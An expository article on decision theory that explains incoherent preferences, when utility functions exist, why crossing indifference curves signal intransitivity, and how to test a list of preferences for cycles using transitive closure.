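# Incoherent preferences as crossing indifference curves, and why a utility function can fail to represent them

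## Preferences, utility functions and indifference curves

In decision theory, an agent has incoherent preferences when its rankings of options contradict one another, for example when it values one apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. No utility function, the usual way of representing preferences as numbers, can describe such an agent.

No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give the apple the same number as both $1 and $2 while giving $2 a higher number than $1. This doesn't explain what the numbers stand for or when an agent can have a utility function, and even some agents with perfectly orderly preferences don't have one.

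### The preference relations

An agent here is anything that ranks options, such as a person or a firm. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) suggests thinking of an agent's preferences as the answers to a long questionnaire with one question for every pair of options. The answers give a ranking but don't show how strongly the agent feels.

The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when it ranks A at least as high as B. Checking both whether A ≽ B and whether B ≽ A gives four possible results.

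| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for A (A ≻ B) |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for B (B ≻ A) |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference (A ~ B) |
| No | No | Preferential gap |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Someone who doesn't care which of two $5 notes they get is indifferent between them. Someone who can't rank a career in law against a career in music, but doesn't think they're equally good either, has a preferential gap. Some definitions don't distinguish the two. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, start from strict preference and define indifference as the absence of strict preference either way, so a gap counts as indifference. Under that definition, an agent that has never ranked an apple against either $1 or $2 would count as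 valuing the apple at both amounts. It is safer to start from weak preference, as *An Elementary Proof That Well-Behaved Utility Functions Exist* does, and distinguish all four cases.

Two conditions on weak preference matter for everything that follows. Completeness means that for every two options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A or both, which rules out gaps. Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Indifference inherits transitivity, since it is just weak preference running both ways. A strict step in a chain also survives: if A ≻ B and B ≽ C, then A ≻ C. (Transitivity gives A ≽ C. If C ≽ A held as well, then B ≽ C ≽ A would give B ≽ A, which contradicts A ≻ B.)

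Suppose the agent with two prices for an apple compares one apple, $1 and $2. It is indifferent between the apple and $1, so $1 ≽ apple. It is also indifferent between the apple and $2, so apple ≽ $2. Transitivity then requires $1 ≽ $2, but the agent, like most, strictly prefers $2 to $1. Its preferences therefore form a cycle from $1 to the apple to $2 and back to $1, and the last step is strict. Preferences are incoherent when they contain a cycle of weak preferences in which at least one step is strict.

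### When numbers can represent preferences

A utility function u assigns one number to each option. It represents an agent's preferences if, for all options x and y,

x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

An agent therefore strictly prefers an option with a higher number and is indifferent between options with equal numbers. The representation problem is to determine which preferences have such a function, and *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) treats it as the central problem of mathematical decision theory.

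Any preferences that a utility function represents must be complete, because for any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. They must also be transitive, because if u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), then u(x) ≥ u(z). Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) call this obvious in *A Representation Theorem for Domains with Discrete and Continuous Variables*. The two-price agent's preferences aren't transitive, so no utility function can represent them.

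If there are finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are also enough to guarantee that an agent's preferences can be represented by a utility function. One such function assigns each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself.

These counts represent the preferences because the preferences are transitive and complete. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as every option that y is at least as good as, so the count for x can't be lower than the count for y. If x ≻ y, the count for x is strictly higher, because it also includes x itself, which y is not at least as good as. Conversely, if the count for x is at least as high as the count for y, then y can't be strictly preferred to x, so by completeness x ≽ y.

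Two agents compare four options: $2, an apple, $1 and nothing. One agent is coherent and values the apple at $1. The other values it at both $1 and $2. Both prefer more money to less and strictly prefer an apple to nothing.

| Option | Count, apple worth $1 | Count, apple worth both $1 and $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 4 | 4 |
| Apple | 3 | 4 |
| $1 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |

The first column matches the coherent agent's ranking exactly. In the second column, the apple gets 4 and $1 gets 3, although the incoherent agent is indifferent between them. Lowering the apple to 3 would fix that, but it would also put the apple below $2, and the agent is indifferent between those two as well.

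Counting fails when there are infinitely many options, because an option may be at least as good as infinitely many others. Blackorby and colleagues give a different construction for countable sets, whose members can be put in a numbered list, even an endless one. The first option on the list gets 0. Each later option that ties with an earlier one gets the same number. One that beats every earlier option gets the highest number so far plus 1, and one that loses to every earlier option gets the lowest minus 1. Any other option gets the number halfway between those of the nearest earlier options ranked above and below it. A number is always available because there is another number between any two, and every option gets its number after finitely many steps. Holdings of whole apples and whole cents form a countable set, so complete and transitive preferences over them always have a utility function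 too.

In all these constructions, only the order of the numbers matters. Replacing 4, 3, 3 and 1 with 100, 7, 7 and −2 gives an equally good utility function for the coherent agent, so the step from 3 to 4 doesn't measure how much better $2 is than an apple. Benavoli and Azzimonti call this kind of utility ordinal, meaning that any transformation that keeps the order keeps the preferences. Expected utility theory, which Belavkin (2014) reviews in *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information*, adds preferences over lotteries and further conditions on them. Under these conditions, the utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes, so the relative sizes of the differences between utilities also matter.

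### Indifference curves

A graph can show preferences over two goods. Each point is a bundle of a apples and m dollars, with apples on one axis and dollars on the other. An indifference curve is a set of bundles among which the agent is indifferent. If the agent has a utility function, an indifference curve is a level set of that function, which is the set of all bundles with the same utility.

An agent that always values an apple at $1 can be represented by the utility function u = a + m, where a is the number of apples and m is the number of dollars. The bundles with utility 4 include four apples and no money, two apples and $2, and no apples and $4. They lie on a straight line that drops by one dollar for each extra apple. The bundles with utility 5 lie on a parallel line further out, and the agent strictly prefers every point on that line to every point on the first. An agent that always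 values an apple at $2 has u = 2a + m, and its lines are twice as steep. The slope gives the marginal rate of substitution, which is the rate at which the agent could trade a small amount of one good for the other and be no better or worse off.

A coherent agent's exchange rate can vary with what it holds. For example, an agent with utility u = a × m has curved indifference curves, and its exchange rate for small trades is m/a dollars per apple. It trades at $2 an apple when it holds one apple and $2, and at $1 an apple when it holds two apples and $2. The agent is coherent because these prices apply to different bundles, whereas the agent at the start of this section has both prices at the same bundle.

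Complete and transitive preferences sort all bundles into classes, each made up of bundles the agent finds equally good. Two different classes can't share a member, since indifference is transitive, and one of them is always strictly better than the other. Belavkin describes a utility function as a map from these ranked classes to numbers that keeps their order. A coherent agent's indifference curves never cross, for the same reason that the 400-metre contour line on a hiking map never meets the 500-metre line, since every spot has only one height.

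### Coherent preferences without a utility function

So far, the preferences without a utility function have also been incomplete or intransitive. But completeness and transitivity do not guarantee a utility function when goods can come in any fraction, because there are then too many bundles to list. The lack of a utility function therefore does not show that preferences are incoherent or incomplete. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, found finance textbooks that contain this mistake. The one by Fama and Miller, for example, lists comparability (another name for completeness) and transitivity as sufficient for a utility function over quantities of goods.

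The standard counterexample is an agent with lexicographic preferences, which rank bundles the way a dictionary orders words. The agent prefers whichever bundle has more apples, regardless of the money, and compares dollars only when two bundles have the same number of apples. So it strictly prefers 1.01 apples and no money to one apple and a million dollars. These preferences are complete, because any two bundles either differ in apples, tie on apples and differ in dollars, or are identical. They are also transitive, for the same reason that alphabetical order is.

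Yet no utility function represents it. Dean's lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2* give a short proof. Suppose such a function u exists.

1. For every quantity of apples a, the agent prefers a apples and $2 to a apples and $1, so u(a, 2) > u(a, 1). There is an interval on the number line between these two values.
2. If b is greater than a, the agent prefers b apples and $1 to a apples and $2, so u(b, 1) > u(a, 2). The whole interval for b lies above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap.
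3. Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), and since the intervals don't overlap, each contains a different one.
4. There would then be at least as many rational numbers as there are possible quantities of apples. But the rational numbers are countable and the real numbers are not.

The agent makes more distinctions than real-valued utilities can represent. The economist Gerard Debreu showed that a complete and transitive preference relation has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some option q in the set satisfies x ≽ q ≽ y. (The option q may tie with x or y.) Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, treats the result as well known and traces the modern proof to a theorem of Cantor on ordered sets.

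The proof of one direction uses the counting argument again, with weights to keep the total finite. We number the markers and give an option a weight of 1/2 if it is at least as good as the first marker and another 1/2 if it is strictly better. The weights are 1/4 and 1/4 for the second marker, 1/8 and 1/8 for the third, and so on, so no option's total exceeds 2. A better option receives every weight that a worse one does, plus at least one more from the marker between them.

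The agent with u = a + m passes the test because a rational total lies between any two different totals, so one bundle for each rational total provides enough markers. The lexicographic agent fails because any marker between (a, 2) and (a, 1) must contain exactly a apples, so the agent would need a separate marker for every possible quantity of apples.

A more familiar sufficient condition is continuity. Roughly, if every bundle in a sequence is at least as good as x, and the sequence approaches a bundle y, then y is also at least as good as x. The same holds for bundles that are at most as good as x. Blackorby and colleagues report Debreu's result that complete, transitive and continuous preferences over a connected set of bundles (one that doesn't fall into separate pieces) always have a continuous utility function. Lexicographic preferences violate continuity. A bundle with no money and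 even slightly more than one apple is better than one apple and $5, but a bundle with no money and exactly one apple is worse.

Whether a lexicographic agent has a utility function can depend on which good the agent puts first. Suppose apples come only whole and money is divisible. If the agent puts apples first, the function a + m/(m + 1) represents its preferences, where a is the number of apples and m the amount of money. Money adds less than 1, so it can break ties but never make up for a missing apple. If the agent puts money first and uses apples to break ties, no utility function exists. Blackorby and colleagues use essentially this example to show that continuity in the divisible goods alone is not enough to guarantee a utility function.

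The lexicographic agent is still coherent. Its preferences are transitive, so they can't contain a cycle with a strict step. Its indifference curves can't cross either, because it is never indifferent between two different bundles and each "curve" is a single point. So the lack of a utility function doesn't by itself prove incoherence. It may result from a cycle, a preferential gap, or a ranking too fine for the real numbers to represent.

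The over-fine ranking can still be represented by something close to a utility function. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that vectors of real numbers, compared in dictionary order, can represent any transitive ordering of any set of alternatives. For the lexicographic agent, the vector is the bundle itself, with apples first. Other orderings need much longer vectors, and Varma points out that even a countably infinite list of components is not always enough. But vectors of any length cannot represent the preferences of the agent that values an apple at both $1 and $2, because dictionary order is transitive and those preferences are not.

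## What follows when two indifference curves cross

An agent that values an apple at both $1 and $2 has two indifference curves through every bundle, one for each price. Suppose it holds 2 apples and $2. At $1 an apple, this bundle is as good as 1 apple and $3. At $2 an apple, it is as good as 1 apple and $4. The two curves cross at the bundle the agent holds, and it can move along either one without minding. By switching between the curves, it can reach bundles far from the one it started with.

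### Why a coherent agent's curves cannot cross

Write (a, m) for a apples and m dollars, and suppose that a coherent agent had both of these curves:

(1, 3) ~ (2, 2) and (2, 2) ~ (1, 4).

Indifference is transitive for a coherent agent, so it would also be indifferent between (1, 3) and (1, 4). But those bundles differ only by a dollar, and the agent prefers more money to less, so it can have either curve but not both.

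An agent with intransitive preferences can have both, and its three comparisons then form a cycle:

(1, 3) ≽ (2, 2) ≽ (1, 4) ≻ (1, 3).

Only the last step is a strict preference, but without it the preferences would be coherent. An agent that cared about neither apples nor money could move along both curves without contradiction, because it would be indifferent among all bundles.

The proof doesn't depend on straight lines or these particular prices, because two different indifference classes never share a bundle. As Border notes in *Technical Results on Regular Preferences and Demand*, this is what economists mean when they say indifference curves don't cross.

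Textbooks usually give the version with a strict preference. In Macmillan's *4.2 Indifference Curves*, two of a consumer's indifference curves cross, and a bundle on one has more of both goods than a bundle on the other. The consumer, Michaela, would have to be indifferent between these bundles, although she prefers the larger one. The same thing happens in the apple example, where half an apple and $3.50 is on the $1 curve through (2, 2), and 1 apple and $4, which is more of both, is on the $2 curve.

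Scott (2002), in *Transitivity is Not Necessary to Show That Indifference Curves Cannot Intersect*, claims that the result doesn't require transitivity. This can be true only under some definitions of a curve. If a curve is any line of bundles among which the agent is indifferent, the two-price agent is a counterexample, since it prefers more money to less and its curves cross at every bundle. If a curve is instead a set of bundles with the same utility, curves cannot cross because no bundle has two utilities. But an agent with a utility function already has transitive preferences, so this definition assumes transitivity.

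### From one crossing to the whole plane

Katja Grace (2021) argues in *Do incoherent entities have stronger reason to become more coherent than less?* that even slight incoherence makes a large class of things implicitly worth the same amount. She uses this to question whether an incoherent agent has any reason to become more coherent. Her example is an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1 across a range of holdings, and also between an apple and $2.

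With only the $1 price, the agent can move along one line on the graph. It may also accept a trade to a better line, but it won't accept one to a worse line. The $2 price lets it move in a second direction. Because the two directions aren't parallel, the agent can combine them to get from any point on the plane to any other, and it is indifferent at every step.

For example, an agent with four apples can sell them for $1 each, then spend the $4 on two apples at $2 each. It now has two apples instead of four, though it was indifferent to both trades. If it had bought only one apple, it would have one apple and $2, which Grace also lists as equal to four apples. If the agent can go into debt, four apples are also equal to owing a dollar and to winning the lottery.

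A third good doesn't escape. Suppose the agent values a loaf of bread at $2. Since $2 buys one apple at one price and two apples at the other, a loaf is worth both one apple and two apples. More generally, the agent can turn any good with a price in dollars into money, and once it has money it can reach any combination of apples and dollars. Grace concludes that with many goods and a single incoherence of this kind, the agent is effectively indifferent between everything. (Three goods can also produce a conflict when each pair has only one exchange rate, if the rates don't fit together around the loop.)

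### The calculation in whole units

The argument about directions assumes that the agent can trade any fraction of an apple. If the agent can trade only whole apples and whole dollars, two non-parallel directions may not be enough, and the gap between the two prices starts to matter.

Buying an apple changes the agent's holdings of apples and dollars by (+1, −1) at the $1 price and by (+1, −2) at the $2 price. Selling reverses the signs. If the agent can borrow both money and apples for as long as it needs to, it can combine these trades to produce any whole-number change in its holdings.

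| Change in holdings | Trades at $1 | Trades at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $1 | Buy 1 apple | Sell 1 apple |
| Lose $1 | Sell 1 apple | Buy 1 apple |
| Gain 1 apple | Buy 2 apples | Sell 1 apple |
| Lose 1 apple | Sell 2 apples | Buy 1 apple |

The agent can change its holdings by x apples and y dollars by buying 2x + y apples at $1 each and selling x + y apples at $2 each, where a negative number means the opposite trade. Its apples change by (2x + y) − (x + y) = x, and its dollars by −(2x + y) + 2(x + y) = y. All bundles therefore form a single web of equivalent options, meaning that the agent can get from any bundle to any other by steps it weakly prefers.

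Now let the prices be $1 and $3. Buying an apple for $1 leaves the number of apples plus the number of dollars unchanged, and buying one for $3 lowers that total by 2, so an agent that starts with an even total can never reach an odd one. The bundles form two webs, one for even totals and one for odd totals, and indifference alone doesn't connect them. Similarly, whole-dollar prices that are $10 apart leave ten separate webs.

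The two webs are separate only if we ignore the agent's taste for money. Suppose the agent has $4 and accepts a free dollar. It now has $5, which moves it from the even web to the odd one. To get back, it buys an apple for $3, sells it for $1, and accepts another free dollar. It has $4 again, and it weakly preferred every step. If free dollars are allowed as steps, the two webs therefore merge into one.

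With prices of $1 and $2, every bundle that contains at least one apple or one dollar is in the same web, even if debt is ruled out. An agent with such a bundle can sell any apples it has for $1 each, which leaves it with only money. It can then gain money by repeatedly buying an apple for $1 and selling it for $2. As long as it has at least $2, it can also lose money by buying an apple for $2 and selling it for $1, which takes it from $2 to $1, for instance.

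The empty bundle is not implicitly equal to the other bundles. An agent with nothing has nothing to trade, and no trade at either price leaves an agent with nothing, because it always receives an apple or some money in return. The agent would accept a free dollar, but no step it weakly prefers would take it back to nothing. So one dollar is still better than nothing, even though it is implicitly equal to a million dollars.

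### Whether incoherence can be confined

Grace suspected that an agent might be incoherent only in a restricted region, but said she hadn't thought it through. This is possible. For example, an agent can be incoherent only in the region where the two prices conflict.

Suppose again that goods are divisible, and that the agent values an apple at $1 however many apples and dollars it has. If this were its only price, its utility function would be u = a + m. But it also values an apple at $2, only for trades that keep it within a small box on the graph, where it has 4 to 6 apples and $4 to $6.

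Consider what happens to this agent if it has $11 and no apples, which is well outside the box.

1. It buys five apples at $1 each and has 5 apples and $6. It is now on the edge of the box.
2. It buys another apple for $2 and has 6 apples and $4.
3. It sells all six apples at $1 each and has $10.

The agent has lost a dollar, although it was indifferent to each trade. So $11 and $10 are in the same web, even though the agent has only one price for an apple at either. The $1 curves run into the box, where the $2 price connects them.

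The agent can repeat the process. With $10, it can buy four apples for $4 and a fifth for $2, then sell all five, which leaves it with $9. With $9, it can again buy four apples for $4, but it can spend only one more dollar at the $2 price before it leaves the box. That buys half an apple, and selling everything leaves it with $8.50. The next round takes it to $8.25. Each round halves the distance to $8, so the agent never gets there. In the other direction, it can approach $12 in the same way but can't reach it by trades at these prices.

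The web therefore contains every bundle whose apples and dollars add up to more than 8 and less than 12. The curves for totals of exactly 8 and exactly 12 touch the box only at a corner, where no trade at $2 is possible. Curves for totals below 8 or above 12 miss the box. All of these curves keep their positions in the ranking. For example, $7 is worse than $8, $8 is worse than anything in the web, and anything in the web is worse than $12, which is worse than $13.

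A band of utility levels has collapsed into one. The transitive closure of the agent's preferences, which adds every comparison that follows from a chain of stated ones, does have a utility function. This function gives each bundle outside the band its usual total, a + m, and gives every bundle within the band the same number, say 10.

The same reasoning works for regions of other shapes. Wherever the two prices conflict, a small trade at the $2 price takes the agent to a slightly higher or lower $1 curve, which connects each curve that enters the region to its neighbours. If the region is in one piece, these connections join all the curves that enter it into one web. The damage therefore depends on how many curves the region cuts across, rather than on its size on the graph.

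- If the prices conflict only when the agent holds between 4 and 4.1 apples, with any amount of money, the region is a thin strip. But it cuts across every curve with a total above 4, and all of them collapse together.
- If the prices conflict wherever the total is between 9.99 and 10.01, the region runs all the way across the graph, but only a two-cent band collapses.

Adding bread back at $2 a loaf makes the usual total a + m + 2b, where b is the number of loaves. If the agent has two prices for apples only when it is in the box and holds no bread, the band still runs from 8 to 12. Bread is affected within the band, where five loaves (a total of 10) are implicitly equal to four loaves and $1 (a total of 9). Outside the band nothing changes, and seven loaves are still better than six. Grace's conclusion about many goods doesn't apply to this agent.

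It does apply, or nearly, if the two prices conflict in the box however much bread the agent holds. Each loaf adds 2 to every total, so the band runs from 10 to 14 with one loaf and from 12 to 16 with two. The overlapping bands link every total above 8 into one web. So the conflict has to be limited to a range of utility levels once all the agent's other possessions count, not just to a range of apples and money.

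An agent can also confine its incoherence by refusing to trade. A commenter on Grace's post points to the distinction between sacred and secular values, where one group can be coherent and the other incoherent as long as the agent won't exchange the two, or will exchange them in only one direction. Suppose an agent would give up any amount of money and apples to gain a friend, but wouldn't give up a friend for any amount of them. Its two prices for an apple create a separate web for each number of friends, and every option in the web for three friends is better than every option in the web for two. This is a lexicographic ranking with a muddle in second place. (If the agent had no preference about such exchanges in either direction, there would be preferential gaps between the webs.)

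This barrier requires the agent to refuse to give up a friend for any sum of money, which is stronger than ordinary reluctance. If the agent would accept even $10 million, the webs would merge, because within a web $10 million is implicitly equal to $1.

### The comparison with contradictions in logic

Grace compares the collapse to explosion, the rule in logic that anything follows from a contradiction. To see why the rule holds, suppose someone accepts both that the shop is open and that it isn't.

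1. The shop is open.
2. So either the shop is open or the moon is made of cheese.
3. The shop isn't open.
4. So the moon is made of cheese.

Any other sentence would have worked in place of the one about the moon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996, latest major revision April 2026), nobody in antiquity seems to have endorsed explosion, and it became standard only with the mathematical logic of the late nineteenth century.

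The likeness is closer in one respect than Grace describes. She says that the agent becomes indifferent between everything in the web, but an agent that can reason by transitivity can also derive strict preferences. Its cycle from $1 to an apple to $2 and back includes a strict preference, so by transitivity $1 is strictly better than $1. The agent can insert this loop into any chain within the web, and so derive every ranking of the options, including that two apples are strictly better than four and that four are strictly better than two. We get indifference only if we take the transitive closure of the agent's weak preferences and let it override the agent's original strict preferences.

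The comparison also fails in another respect. Step 2 of the argument about the shop introduces a sentence unrelated to shops, which is why no contradiction stays confined in classical logic. Transitivity allows no such step. It connects two options only if a chain of comparisons already links them, so incoherence spreads only among options linked by exchange rates. The agent with the box therefore keeps its ranking of $12 and $13 even if we apply transitivity without restriction.

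Using transitivity here is also a problem because the two-price agent already violates it. The agent is indifferent between $1 and an apple, and between an apple and $2, but not between $1 and $2. To say that it is "really" indifferent between four apples and two, we have to apply the same failed inference to a longer chain. Someone with contradictory beliefs about the shop, by contrast, hasn't necessarily broken any of the rules in the four steps.

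Which bundles the agent can reach by trading doesn't depend on transitivity. If someone offers the agent the right trades one at a time, and it accepts them, it will go from four apples to two whether or not it ever compares the two bundles. If someone offers to swap its four apples for two directly, it will refuse. The web accurately shows which bundles the agent can reach, but we have to assume transitivity to conclude that the agent values them equally.

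One way to supply the assumption is to treat the web as what the agent is committed to. People often tell someone who admits that A is as good as B and that B is as good as C that A must be as good as C, even if that person had never thought about it. The paper *Abstract rationality* allows for this kind of criticism by applying three conditions from the logic of belief (consistency, completeness and closedness) to attitudes in general, including preferences. Roughly, attitudes are closed if they include whatever follows from them. The two-price agent's preferences aren't closed, and closing them would add that $1 is at least as good as $2, which contradicts a preference the agent already has.

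Alternatively, we can treat the web as a consequence that the agent never draws. Grace notes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything, just as people with slightly inconsistent beliefs don't think they believe everything. According to another commenter on her post, this could happen because people can't hold an entire situation in mind, so they compare options by whichever features stand out. In a hypothetical example, someone prefers five lovely plates plus ten ugly ones to just the five lovely plates, because it's more stuff. They then prefer five decent plates to the mixed set, and five lovely plates to five decent ones, because the average quality is higher. These choices don't come from a general ranking of plates, and nothing forces the person to combine them into one.

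Logicians who reject explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails everything, take a similar view of contradictory beliefs. Logics without this principle are called paraconsistent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Bohr's theory of the atom as a case that seems to need one. In Bohr's theory an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, according to which an orbiting electron must radiate. Physicists rightly didn't infer every possible claim about electrons from this. Someone can use a paraconsistent logic without believing that contradictions are true. Tanaka, Berto and colleagues (2013), in *Paraconsistency*, say that telling a person with contradictory beliefs that they are committed to every proposition is unproductive, and does little more than point out that the beliefs are inconsistent. One could say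 the same of telling the two-price agent that it values everything equally.

Paraconsistent logics stop the spread in different ways, and one of the oldest methods applies to preferences with almost no change. In discussive logic, which the Polish logician Jaśkowski developed in 1948, several people contribute to a discussion, each consistent but disagreeing with the others. A claim holds in the discussion if at least one of them accepts it, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two claims from different people can't simply be joined into one. We can model the two-price agent as two speakers who both like money, one of whom values an apple at $1 and the other at $2. The route from four apples to two requires selling at one speaker's price and buying at the other's, so neither speaker accepts the whole route, though both say that four apples are better than two.

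This model protects the agent's taste for money by giving it to both speakers. In 1970, Rescher and Manor suggested a method that takes every maximal consistent subset of a set of statements, without protecting any of them in advance, and accepts whatever follows from at least one of these subsets. The two-price agent has three attitudes: an apple is worth $1, an apple is worth $2, and more money is better. If we require transitivity, any two of these are consistent, but all three together are not.

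| Attitudes kept | Attitude dropped | Four apples compared with two |
|---|---|---|
| Apple worth $1, more money is better | Apple worth $2 | Four are strictly better |
| Apple worth $2, more money is better | Apple worth $1 | Four are strictly better |
| Apple worth $1, apple worth $2 | More money is better | Equally good |

Grace's web is the last row, which the agent would have to accept if it became transitive by keeping both prices and giving up its preference for more money. But it could give up one of the prices instead, and then four apples would be better than two, as it originally thought. None of the three rows makes two apples better than four, so even this permissive method is far from allowing every ranking. The argument that the agent is committed to the web has to treat its prices as firmer than its preference for more money. But most people are surely much less sure what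 an apple is worth than that $2 is better than $1.

Preferences can also remain useful when they are intransitive. Consumer surplus measures how much a buyer gains or loses when prices change. Fountain (1981), in *Consumer Surplus when Preferences are Intransitive*, shows that economists can calculate it in the usual way, as an area beside a demand curve, whether or not the buyer's preferences are transitive. Without transitivity, the figure is a hypothetical compensation payment. It no longer measures a change in utility, and it isn't exactly what the buyer would be willing to pay.

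The behaviour of a mildly incoherent agent may look ordinary too. AI Impacts, a research organisation, compares a creature that always values red balls at 12 times as much as blue balls with one that values them inconsistently, and judges the two very similar, except that the consistent one wastes a little less. This similarity fits a creature that mostly faces one trade at a time and only occasionally goes through a loop of trades. It would be hard to explain if the inconsistent creature valued everything equally.

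## Testing a list of stated preferences for cycles

The two-price agent's cycle has only three steps, so we can find it by eye. A cycle in a longer list of preferences may run through a dozen comparisons and be hard to spot. For any finite list, a mechanical test finds every option in a cycle and every strict preference that a cycle contradicts.

Suppose someone compares slices of pizza and has five strict preferences:

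- tomato over onion
- onion over pineapple
- pineapple over mushroom
- mushroom over onion
- mushroom over anchovy

The preferences among onion, pineapple and mushroom form a cycle, with tomato ranked above all three and anchovy below them. The cycle comes from *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, where someone with these preferences makes a series of trades and ends up with the slice they started with, minus a penny.

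The person could easily end up with such preferences, for example by judging toppings on taste, price and healthiness and preferring whichever topping wins on two of the three.

| Feature | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Onion | Pineapple | Mushroom |
| Price | Pineapple | Mushroom | Onion |
| Healthiness | Mushroom | Onion | Pineapple |

Onion beats pineapple on taste and healthiness, pineapple beats mushroom on taste and price, and mushroom beats onion on price and healthiness. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, describe a similar case, in which a Mr Jones compares three properties by cost, space and location.

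### Arrows and webs

To run the test, draw a point for each option and an arrow from x to y whenever the agent weakly prefers x to y. Indifference gives two arrows, one each way. Then mark the arrows that stand for strict preferences. In this example, all five do.

Strict arrows are worth marking separately, because inferring them from weak arrows can lead to two mistakes. By definition, x ≻ y when x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x doesn't. If we ask only whether onion is at least as good as pineapple, and never ask the reverse, a "yes" will look like a strict preference. Someone who likes three toppings equally could then say "yes" three times and appear to have a strict cycle. Conversely, if a person strictly prefers onion on Monday and pineapple on Tuesday, there are arrows both ways, and the definition turns a contradiction into indifference. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg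 Representation for General Preferences*, describe a version of the test by Chambers and Echenique that avoids both mistakes by using one relation for weak preferences and another for strict ones.

The next step is to compute the transitive closure, which adds an arrow from x to y whenever a chain of arrows leads from x to y. Warshall's algorithm, which the computer scientist Stephen Warshall published in 1962, uses each option once as a middle stop. For every arrow into that option and every arrow out of it, the algorithm adds an arrow from the start of the first to the end of the second.

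| Middle stop | Arrows in from | Arrows out to | New arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | None | Onion | None |
| Onion | Tomato, mushroom | Pineapple | Tomato → pineapple, mushroom → pineapple |
| Pineapple | Tomato, onion, mushroom | Mushroom | Tomato → mushroom, onion → mushroom |
| Mushroom | Tomato, onion, pineapple | Onion, pineapple, anchovy | Pineapple → onion, tomato → anchovy, onion → anchovy, pineapple → anchovy |
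| Anchovy | All four others | None | None |

The five original arrows have become thirteen. (The table leaves out arrows from an option to itself.)

One pass is enough because, after each step, every chain whose middle stops have all been dealt with has a direct arrow from its start to its end. After onion, for example, this covers every chain whose middle stops are all tomato or onion. When we get to pineapple, any chain that also goes through pineapple splits into a part before it and a part after it. Each part already has a direct arrow, so joining the two gives a direct arrow for the whole chain. After the last option, every chain has one. With n options there are at most n³ combinations of start, middle and end to check, which is 125 for five slices and a million for a hundred.

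We next group options that can reach one another by following arrows. Onion, pineapple and mushroom form one such web of equivalent options, which graph theorists call a strongly connected component. Tomato and anchovy are each in a web of their own, because no arrow leads to tomato and none leads out of anchovy. All arrows between two webs go the same way, because arrows in both directions would make them a single web.

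The preferences are incoherent exactly when some strict arrow has both ends in the same web. If x ≻ y and both are in the same web, a chain leads from y back to x, and adding the strict step from x to y completes a cycle. Conversely, the options in any cycle can all reach one another, so they are in the same web, and any strict step in the cycle has both ends there. In the example, the three strict preferences in the circle each have both ends in the same web, while tomato over onion and mushroom over anchovy each connect different webs.

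The test should look for cycles with at least one strict preference, not just cycles in which every preference is strict. The two-price agent's cycle has only one strict step, so a search for entirely strict cycles would miss it. Gorno and Monteiro use an example with the same structure to show that ruling out entirely strict cycles is a weaker condition than coherence.

A utility function that kept all the strict preferences in the circle would need

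u(onion) > u(pineapple) > u(mushroom) > u(onion),

so the number for onion would have to be greater than itself. The other two preferences cause no trouble, since tomato can have a higher number than all three toppings and anchovy a lower one.

### When a list has a coherent completion

Most lists leave out some comparisons. The pizza list covers only five of the ten possible pairs, so it wouldn't be a complete ranking even without the cycle. We can ask whether a list has an extension, which is a complete and transitive ranking that includes every weak preference on the list and keeps every strict preference strict.

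Szpilrajn proved in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* (1930) that every transitive list of strict preferences has an extension. In 1976, Kotaro Suzumura showed that an extension exists exactly when no cycle on the list contains a strict step, so the list doesn't have to be transitive. Bossert and Suzumura call this condition consistency, and it is the same as coherence here.

A list with a cycle that contains a strict step has no extension, and this is the easier direction to prove. Suppose the cycle starts with the strict step x ≻ y and then leads from y back to x. An extension would have to include every step from y to x, so by transitivity it would rank y at least as high as x. This contradicts x ≻ y, which the extension must also include.

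For the other direction, we build an extension of a coherent list, starting with its transitive closure. Taking the closure could turn a strict preference x ≻ y into a tie only if a chain led from y back to x, and a coherent list has no such chain. Gorno and Monteiro prove that a list is coherent exactly when its closure keeps all its strict preferences.

The closure is transitive but may still have gaps, which are pairs x and y where neither is ranked at least as high as the other. We can fill these one at a time by adding x ≽ y and taking the closure again. This can't undo a strict preference. If it did, it would add some a ≽ b where b ≻ a held before. That new comparison must have relied on x ≽ y, so a ≽ x and y ≽ b already held. But then y ≽ b ≽ a ≽ x also held, so y was already ranked at least as high as x and there was no gap to fill.

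If there are finitely many options, we can complete the ranking by filling the gaps one at a time. The proof for infinitely many options uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice. *Theory Szpilrajn*, which is computer-checked, gives this proof for any transitive preferences. It also shows that we never have to fill a gap with a tie.

Suppose the person with the pizza list gives up their preference for pineapple over mushroom. The four remaining preferences are tomato over onion, onion over pineapple, mushroom over onion and mushroom over anchovy. The closure adds tomato over pineapple and mushroom over pineapple, which leaves four pairs unranked.

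1. Fill the gap between tomato and mushroom by putting tomato higher. Tomato is now also better than anchovy, since mushroom is.
2. Fill the gap between pineapple and anchovy by putting pineapple higher. Onion is now also better than anchovy, since it is better than pineapple.

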